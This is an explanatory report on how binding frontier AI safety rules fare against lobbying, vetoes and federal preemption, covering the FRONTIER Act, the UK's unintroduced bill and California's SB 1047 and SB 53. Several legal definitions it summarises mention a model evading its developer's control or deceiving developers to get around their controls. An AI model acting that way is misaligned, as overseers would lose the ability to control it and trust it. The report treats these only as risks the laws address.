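# How well national AI safety rules survive lobbying, vetoes and federal preemption

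## What a binding AI safety rule is and how it can be undone

AI safety regulation requires the makers of AI systems to limit the harm those systems can do. Its most disputed part covers extreme dangers from the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A typical example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading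 its developer's control.

Under the bill, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to undergo a yearly independent audit and to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Duties like these are binding rules, meaning safety requirements that a government can enforce by penalty or court order. The bill's penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

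A voluntary commitment has no such backing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, relies on voluntary cooperation from companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that this does not guarantee AISI access to models before release, or any action when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

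Lawmakers usually identify frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the common threshold is 10^26. Many bills then reserve the heaviest duties for companies that also meet a financial threshold. Utah's HB 286 of 2026 set this at $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with AI spending over three years. Its large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and its very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

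A binding AI safety rule may not last after it passes. It is durable if it stays in force, with its main duties intact and enforced, after its opponents have tried to remove it.

### Why a careful company might want a rule for everyone

The economic case for binding rules starts from competition between AI companies. Safety work costs money and, often worse, takes time. A company that spends three months testing a model releases it three months after a rival that skips the tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats the result as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each believes it gains by cutting back on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that an accident would also harm other companies. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, so it keeps the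 savings from cutting corners while its competitors bear most of the losses.

A regulatory floor is a minimum safety requirement that applies to every covered developer, so that none gains by skipping it. If the law requires every covered developer to test for three months, a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors by testing. If it does more than the law requires, only the extra work puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

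*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model in which a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety investment, θ, with one value for the company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another for the specialists who adapt it to particular fields. The builder then decides how much to invest in performance and in safety, and the specialists decide after it. Nobody may invest less in safety than their own θ. As the title suggests, a weak minimum may backfire. The model also assumes that the minimum stays fixed while everyone invests, which real legislatures don't guarantee.

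A safety rule can lose much of its effect before it is repealed if companies doubt it will last. Suppose a company would save $40 million by skipping a safety measure but face $100 million in penalties for doing so. If the company is sure the law will still be in force when regulators apply it, it complies. If it puts the odds at one in three, the expected penalty falls to about $33 million and skipping the measure pays. In general, compliance pays only if q × P is greater than s, where q is the company's estimate of the chance that the rule survives, P is the penalty and s is the saving. Even a company that trusts the law has to consider its rivals, because if they expect repeal and have stopped testing, it faces the same competitive disadvantage it would face without the law. The company may also gain by lobbying against the rule. If $10 million of lobbying would be certain to eliminate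 it, the company would end up $30 million better off than if it had complied.

This is an inference from incentives, not a record of how AI companies have behaved, and there are some reasons to doubt it. A company that has already spent the money to hire testers and build monitoring may come to like a law that makes its rivals do the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could even raise the industry's profits by averting an accident that would turn the public against AI. And if a rule lasts only two years, any safety plans and incident reports that companies published under it still remain. But the argument for making caution affordable does require companies to believe the rule will last, and that belief depends on what they have seen happen to earlier rules.

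A more drastic response to the race is to replace the competing companies with a consolidated project, a single national or multinational organisation that does all frontier AI development in its territory. No domestic rival could then get ahead by being less careful, though competitors abroad still might. The project's caution would depend heavily on internal safety governance, meaning the rules, boards, officers and procedures by which an organisation that builds AI restrains itself. Even if consolidation ended the race, these arrangements might be no harder to undo than a statute.

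### How federal law displaces state law in the United States

Much of the American fight over AI rules is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Each of the 50 states passes its own statutes and can regulate companies that do business there, even if their headquarters are elsewhere. Federal law can override those statutes because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes it "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow whatever their own state's law provides.

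*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, divides preemption into express and implied. In express preemption, the text of a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces certain state laws. In implied preemption, the text does not state this and courts infer it. They may find field preemption, where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves the states no room to regulate. The Supreme Court has held this of nuclear safety. Courts may also find a conflict, either because nobody can comply with both laws at once or because the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to do.

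Every version of preemption depends on what Congress intended, which leaves judges considerable latitude. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety. Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Preemption can also extend beyond an express clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car safety case, the Court held that federal rules impliedly displaced state claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Legislators try to prevent this with savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law they want to keep, but a federal AI statute could still displace more state law than its sponsors intended.

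How much authority states lose to federal preemption depends on whether the federal law sets a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while floor preemption overrides only weaker state rules. If Congress required annual audits, a state law requiring two a year would be preempted under a ceiling but survive under a floor. A state law requiring one every three years would be preempted either way, but this would matter little because companies would have to undergo the annual audit anyway.

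As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling by stopping states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan published a revised outline that turns the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). With a floor, somebody has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, and the answer is far from obvious when a state demands faster incident reports than Congress does but no audits.

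A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists among the industry's setbacks. Shorter versions keep returning, including a three-year one in a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released the month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who wrote Utah's HB 286, said of the idea at a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

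A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. Preemption needs a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency makes under powers Congress has given it. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore used tools that a president does control. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is a committed opponent of the order, but the doctrine that Adkins and colleagues set out supports him on this point. A state statute stays in force until a court strikes it down or the state's own legislature changes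 it, though lawsuits and the loss of federal money can persuade a legislature to make that change.

### The ways to undo a rule

Opponents can stop or narrow a rule well before it binds anyone. A government can promise a bill and never introduce it, as the UK's did. Drafters can weaken the text, as critics said happened over successive versions of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign that code voluntarily, but the underlying duties are law. A governor can veto a bill, as California's did with SB 1047 in 2024, or require narrower duties before signing it, as New York's did with the RAISE Act in 2025.

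Once the rule is law, legislators can delay it, as Utah's did in 2026 by postponing the start date of an act on transferring social media data between services. They can also replace it under pressure from litigation, as Colorado's did when they rewrote the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Congress can preempt it, as the FRONTIER Act, in the form introduced, was meant to do to frontier safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. A later government can repeal it, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI.

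Officials can also leave a rule on the books and not enforce it. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, UK AI minister Narayan (2026) gave an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. The factory inspectorate was created only in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

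Changing a rule does not always weaken safety, since amendments also fix bad drafting and remove duties that nobody could have carried out. The content of a change therefore matters more than its label. Assessing it means asking what the rule originally required, what it requires now, who pushed for the change, and which veto point they got it through. A veto point is a person or body whose agreement is needed to pass, change or repeal a rule.

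The institution that pushes against a rule can be different from the one that blocks it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in that senate. The White House, which has no vote in Utah, applied the pressure, and the state senate was the veto point.

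### The bill the UK never introduced

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers plan for the session, that it would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an exasperated opinion piece published some 20 months later, a draft bill due at the end of 2024 never appeared, and neither did a consultation that the government had said the previous autumn was coming. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no dedicated AI bill. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found only minor AI provisions, chiefly powers to create "sandboxes" where companies can test new products under controlled conditions.

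Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement on the bill under him. Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, but it lacked government backing, and bills from individual members rarely become law. Narayan told an audience in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit it to a frontier bill.

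Burnham changed his tone at the end of November, after a letter from AISI on the growing risks and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had probably enabled. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its proposed guardrails include prompt incident reporting by developers and independent checks on how they manage risk. A frontier AI bill could have imposed such duties in Britain, but they are now aims for an international agreement, alongside a request that companies be transparent. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security, covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* casts doubt on whether even the G20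 timetable will hold, given his first four months in office.

At the start there was a promise of requirements but no text. There is still no statute, and *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps this leaves, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, compel incident reports or halt a deployment. Who pushed for the change is hard to establish, because ministers never introduced a bill, so there are no amendments, recorded votes or veto message to show who objected. The Computer Weekly piece blames a false belief in government that a country must choose between innovation and regulation, but that is one critic's reading. The veto point is the government itself, which decides what goes into its own legislative programme. The committee behind *Guardrails for growth* has now asked ministers for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. According to Society for Computers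 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, with legal powers to pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment.

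## California's SB 1047: amended in the legislature, vetoed by the governor

Unlike Britain's promised bill, California's Senate Bill 1047 has a full record of drafts and votes. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the most powerful models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions: the original, ten amended texts and the final one, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, on 9 September. Wiener had already dropped or softened several of the bill's duties by the time Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

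### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, adapting it with further training, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would reset the compute thresholds every year, but it could not lower the dollar thresholds, which rose with inflation.

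The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not define mass casualties, whereas the FRONTIER Act later set a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

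The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would in effect have been a safety framework with legal force. It had to describe the tests the company would run, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and the procedure for changing the protocol, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full one on request.

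Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The bill's heaviest duty was not to release the model, or use it for anything much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could decide what its protocol contained, but publishing one did not allow it to release a model it had found to be seriously dangerous.

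The bill also required developers of covered models to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, including dangers from models too small for the bill to cover.

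Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that meant up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus damages. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. That comparison could have raised standards over time, because a company that kept a weak protocol while others improved theirs would have looked careless in court.

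### From the first draft to the final text

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centred on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other duties, which otherwise all applied. But companies often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and a wrong certification carried a criminal risk.

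The drafters soon eased this. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) protected a developer that made a good-faith error if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The final text had no such determination, so the full set of duties applied to every covered model.

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
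|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Exemption | For models that the developer certified as lacking hazardous capabilities | None |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Official guidance and industry best practice | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it |
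| Ban on training | Yes, while an unreasonable risk remains | No; the ban applies to use and release |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Safety protocol | Copy to a new state division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the attorney general on request |
| Audits | Required, but by third parties only "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
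| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the new division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors and advisers, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalties for unsafe development | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; no harm necessary | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat; could include deleting the model | No harm necessary; no mention of deletion |
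| Pricing | Public price lists for models and computing | None |

Some amendments strengthened the bill. The amended version required developers to hire an independent auditor every year instead of using outsiders only where appropriate, gave the public access to the safety protocols, and let more people report dangers safely. The new shutdown rule also fixed a problem for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Dropping the price lists did not reduce safety. Other amendments weakened the bill by removing the ban on dangerous training, requiring developers only to consider guidance rather than implement it, and taking away most of the state's power to fine a company before anyone was hurt.

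### The August amendments

Many of these changes came in August 2024, after Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, asked for amendments. In a letter dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if it were substantially amended. The company mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was so new that the state might prescribe the wrong measures and lock the industry into them. It proposed letting companies write their own protocols and holding them liable if a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

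The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Four of the changes would have had the most effect on how the bill worked.

The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued safety guidance. Anthropic had argued that such an office would have a vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models. The amendments moved some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could still have issued guidance and set binding rules for auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one person from the AI industry and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, would have approved both. Members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

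Amendments changed the bill's legal standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. The original standard required a developer's safety protocol to give grounds for believing that critical harm would not happen. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, and it judges the company's conduct rather than the result. A developer that took sensible precautions and still suffered a disaster would therefore have had a much better defence.

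The amendments also removed references to perjury. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the bill no longer made it a crime to sign a false one.

Amendments narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred. Suppose a developer published a testing plan, skipped the tests and released a model that harmed nobody. Under the original bill, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the development cost. Under the final bill, the attorney general could have sought a penalty only if the violation posed an imminent threat, but could still have asked a court to order the company to run the tests.

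Wiener kept some provisions that Anthropic had asked him to change, including the customer checks for computing clusters, the broad whistleblower protection and the 72-hour deadline, which the company had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Its remaining worries included the attorney general's injunctions and how the agency's guidance would interact with the mandatory audits.

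Anthropic's position was close to that of a careful company that wants a rule for everyone. It already had a safety framework similar to the one the bill required, so compliance would have cost it relatively little, and it complained to Newsom that some competitors had no framework while others were vague about theirs. The same interest gave it a reason to want the law to match its existing practices. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, told KQED that legislators had "watered down" the bill and that its remaining value was mainly symbolic. That goes too far, because the bill still required audits and banned the release of dangerous models, but he was right that the state had lost much of its enforcement power.

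### The votes

Legislators supported the bill by wide margins before and after the amendments. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it unanimously on 19 June. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

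Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become milder. The most likely explanation is that few people outside the legislature were paying attention in May, and the country's largest technology companies had started to by August.

### Who lobbied and what they argued

OpenAI argued that AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. Meta warned that it would make California unfavourable for AI development, and Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, as ThePrint reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, called it premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

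The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News. It also made and released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto.

The most damaging opposition may have come from Newsom's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and other Democrats in Congress said the bill could stifle innovation. Some of them wrote to Newsom on 15 August and to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). They welcomed the new amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Rivas still voted for it, as did Wicks, according to the list of votes in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

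The argument for leaving catastrophic AI risks to Congress had some merit, because those risks cross state borders. Anthropic agreed in principle but doubted that Congress would act in time. It was right for at least the next two years, since Obernolte and Trahan did not introduce the FRONTIER Act until July 2026.

Besides Anthropic, the bill's supporters included Elon Musk, whose company xAI it would probably have covered, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Prominent AI researchers, some employees of the AI labs and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* also backed it. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). They and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, argued that the state should prevent disasters instead of waiting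 for them. In *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters claimed that more than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September.

The August concessions won over one frontier developer, which still had reservations. OpenAI, Meta and Google remained opposed, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on 22 August, a week after the committee vote. Wiener had made the bill easier to comply with, but many opponents objected to any state law of this kind, so no amendment could have satisfied them.

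### What the lobbying disclosures show

California requires companies that lobby its government to report what they spend each quarter. Google reported more than $10.7 million for July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total by any company in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024), a non-profit news site. The August amendments to SB 1047, the final votes and the veto all happened in that quarter, but the money may not all have been spent on defeating the bill.

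Most of Google's lobbying spending probably had a purpose other than opposing SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) noted that Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets. Nearly $10 million of the total went to two associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Taxpayers Association, which spent almost all of it on media consulting and advertising. According to LAist, Google's filing named more than 30 bills and gave no breakdown among them, so outsiders can't tell from the filing how much the company spent against SB 1047.

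The earlier figures also cover more than SB 1047. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on the bill and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). OpenAI lobbied California officials for the first time that year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

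Campaign donations are recorded separately. LAist found that on 13 September Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, so the money could not have changed that result, though they might still have faced an override vote. No disclosure would capture a phone call from a member of Congress, a friendship with the governor or a threat to move a company out of the state. Spending data can establish that opponents had far more resources than they needed to be heard, but not what persuaded Newsom.

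### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected one of the industry's main arguments, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he gave four objections to the bill.

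The governor thought SB 1047 regulated the wrong models. By covering only the largest and most expensive ones, he argued, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He was right that the bill left out smaller models, since no model that cost less than $100 million to train could be covered unless it was a fine-tuned version of a larger one. But regulating large models would not have made small ones any more dangerous. A broader bill would have closed the gap, though the companies asking for a veto would have liked it even less.

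He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The duties did apply to a whole model, even when most customers used it to draft emails, but the harms in the bill come from what a model can do. If a chatbot can help someone build a biological weapon, selling it as an office assistant does not make it less dangerous. Judging a system by where it is used makes more sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring.

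His remaining objections were that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their capabilities were heading, and that a framework had to keep pace with the technology. In the second objection, he overlooked the agency's power to reset the compute threshold every year, although the fixed dollar amounts limited that power. The first was harder to answer, because in 2024 nobody had much data on how likely these catastrophes were, and even Anthropic described strategies for reducing the risks as closer to scientific research than to established practice. Newsom proposed to fill the gap with a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

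A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, which he would have had to veto if he had held firmly to his first two objections to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by training compute, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and does not depend on whether a company deploys a model in a high-risk setting. It reserves its main duties for developers with large revenues.

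Newsom's wish for more evidence fits the sequence of events better. The expert group reported before SB 53 passed and recommended an approach of "trust but verify", according to Anthropic, which endorsed the new bill. Anthropic said the main difference was that SB 53 relied on disclosure where SB 1047 had "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown capability and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom thus seems to have cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models the bill covered, even though his veto message devoted more space to that question.

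### Two readings of the veto

Newsom may have vetoed the bill on its merits. He said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. That year he had also signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, despite opposition from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group. In 2025 he signed SB 53 after what GovTech called a last-ditch lobbying effort by technology groups with more than $200 million in funding. If he had simply done what technology companies wanted, he would have vetoed that bill too. On this view, he wanted transparency first and heavier duties later, once there was evidence for them.

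The bill's supporters thought Governor Newsom had yielded to pressure. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said the result showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom had close ties to that industry. Google's founders attended his wedding, the chief executive of Salesforce is godfather to his oldest child, and more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help him survive a recall election. His choice of Fei-Fei Li for the expert group strengthened the suspicion because she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

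The critics' best quotation comes from Newsom himself. In a mid-September interview with the *Los Angeles Times*, he called SB 1047 one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", adding "in terms of how persuasive they are". He was explaining how evenly the bill had divided people, having just watched two AI experts argue opposite sides backstage at a conference. Taken literally, the remark means he was open to persuasion, not that lobbyists had bought him. But it also suggests that, two weeks before his veto, he had no settled view of a bill the legislature had spent seven months revising, which gave anyone who could get him on the phone a great deal of influence.

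The evidence doesn't settle why Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 shows that his stated objections were not the whole explanation, but he might well have signed that lighter law whether he sincerely thought SB 1047's duties were too heavy or had given in to the companies. The two explanations have different implications for whether such rules last. If he objected on the merits, sponsors can respond by redrafting, as Wiener did in August and again the following year. If he was responding to pressure, redrafting would help only to the extent that it reduced the number of powerful opponents, and a bill that imposed real costs on the largest companies would always have some.

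### Why the legislature did not override the veto

The California legislature can override a governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the Senate this takes 27 votes, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), and 30 senators had voted for the final bill. In the 80-member Assembly it takes 54, and 48 members had voted yes. Supporters would have needed six more Assembly votes without losing any, most likely from the 16 seats with no recorded yes or no vote.

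An override was formally possible, but Democrats who had backed the bill when it was popular in the chamber would have had to defy a governor of their own party. Pelosi and other senior Democrats were also on his side. The *Los Angeles Times* described an override as a major hurdle that would be unusual to clear. Newsom had also offered legislators an easier alternative by promising to work with them on a new bill the next year.

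The timing made an override even harder, because Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the final votes, near the end of a two-year session, and a new legislature took over in December. FastDemocracy's record of the bill ends on the day of the veto, with the Senate's reconsideration still pending. Wiener started again with a new bill, SB 53.

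## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: narrower rules that became law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the expert group he had promised, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, while the group was still working. It was then a small bill about whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. The group published its final report in June, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a transparency law for frontier developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency and reporting had "perhaps" given him the go-ahead.

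### How legislators widened SB 53 and then narrowed it

At first the legislature made the new bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out amendments that followed the expert group's recommendations more closely. Developers would have to state the capability thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, report imminent threats within 24 hours, and disclose whether they could shut a model down. From 2030, they would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

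By early September much of this had gone. In a new analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally. The higher revenue threshold made little difference to the biggest companies, which earn far more than $500 million, but all of them benefited from the removal of the audit requirement.

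At least one change broadened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that number to 50.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it, along with unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Its analysis doesn't show which opponent obtained which cut, but it leaves little doubt that legislators made the cuts for the bill's opponents.

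### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, reproduced in *SB 53* by the legislative tracker GovBuddy, covers a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning count toward the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

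A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its defences against theft, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

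The statute doesn't set a standard that the framework has to meet, so a company could comply by writing a weak one and following it. The law also penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

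Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, while the final law covers theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

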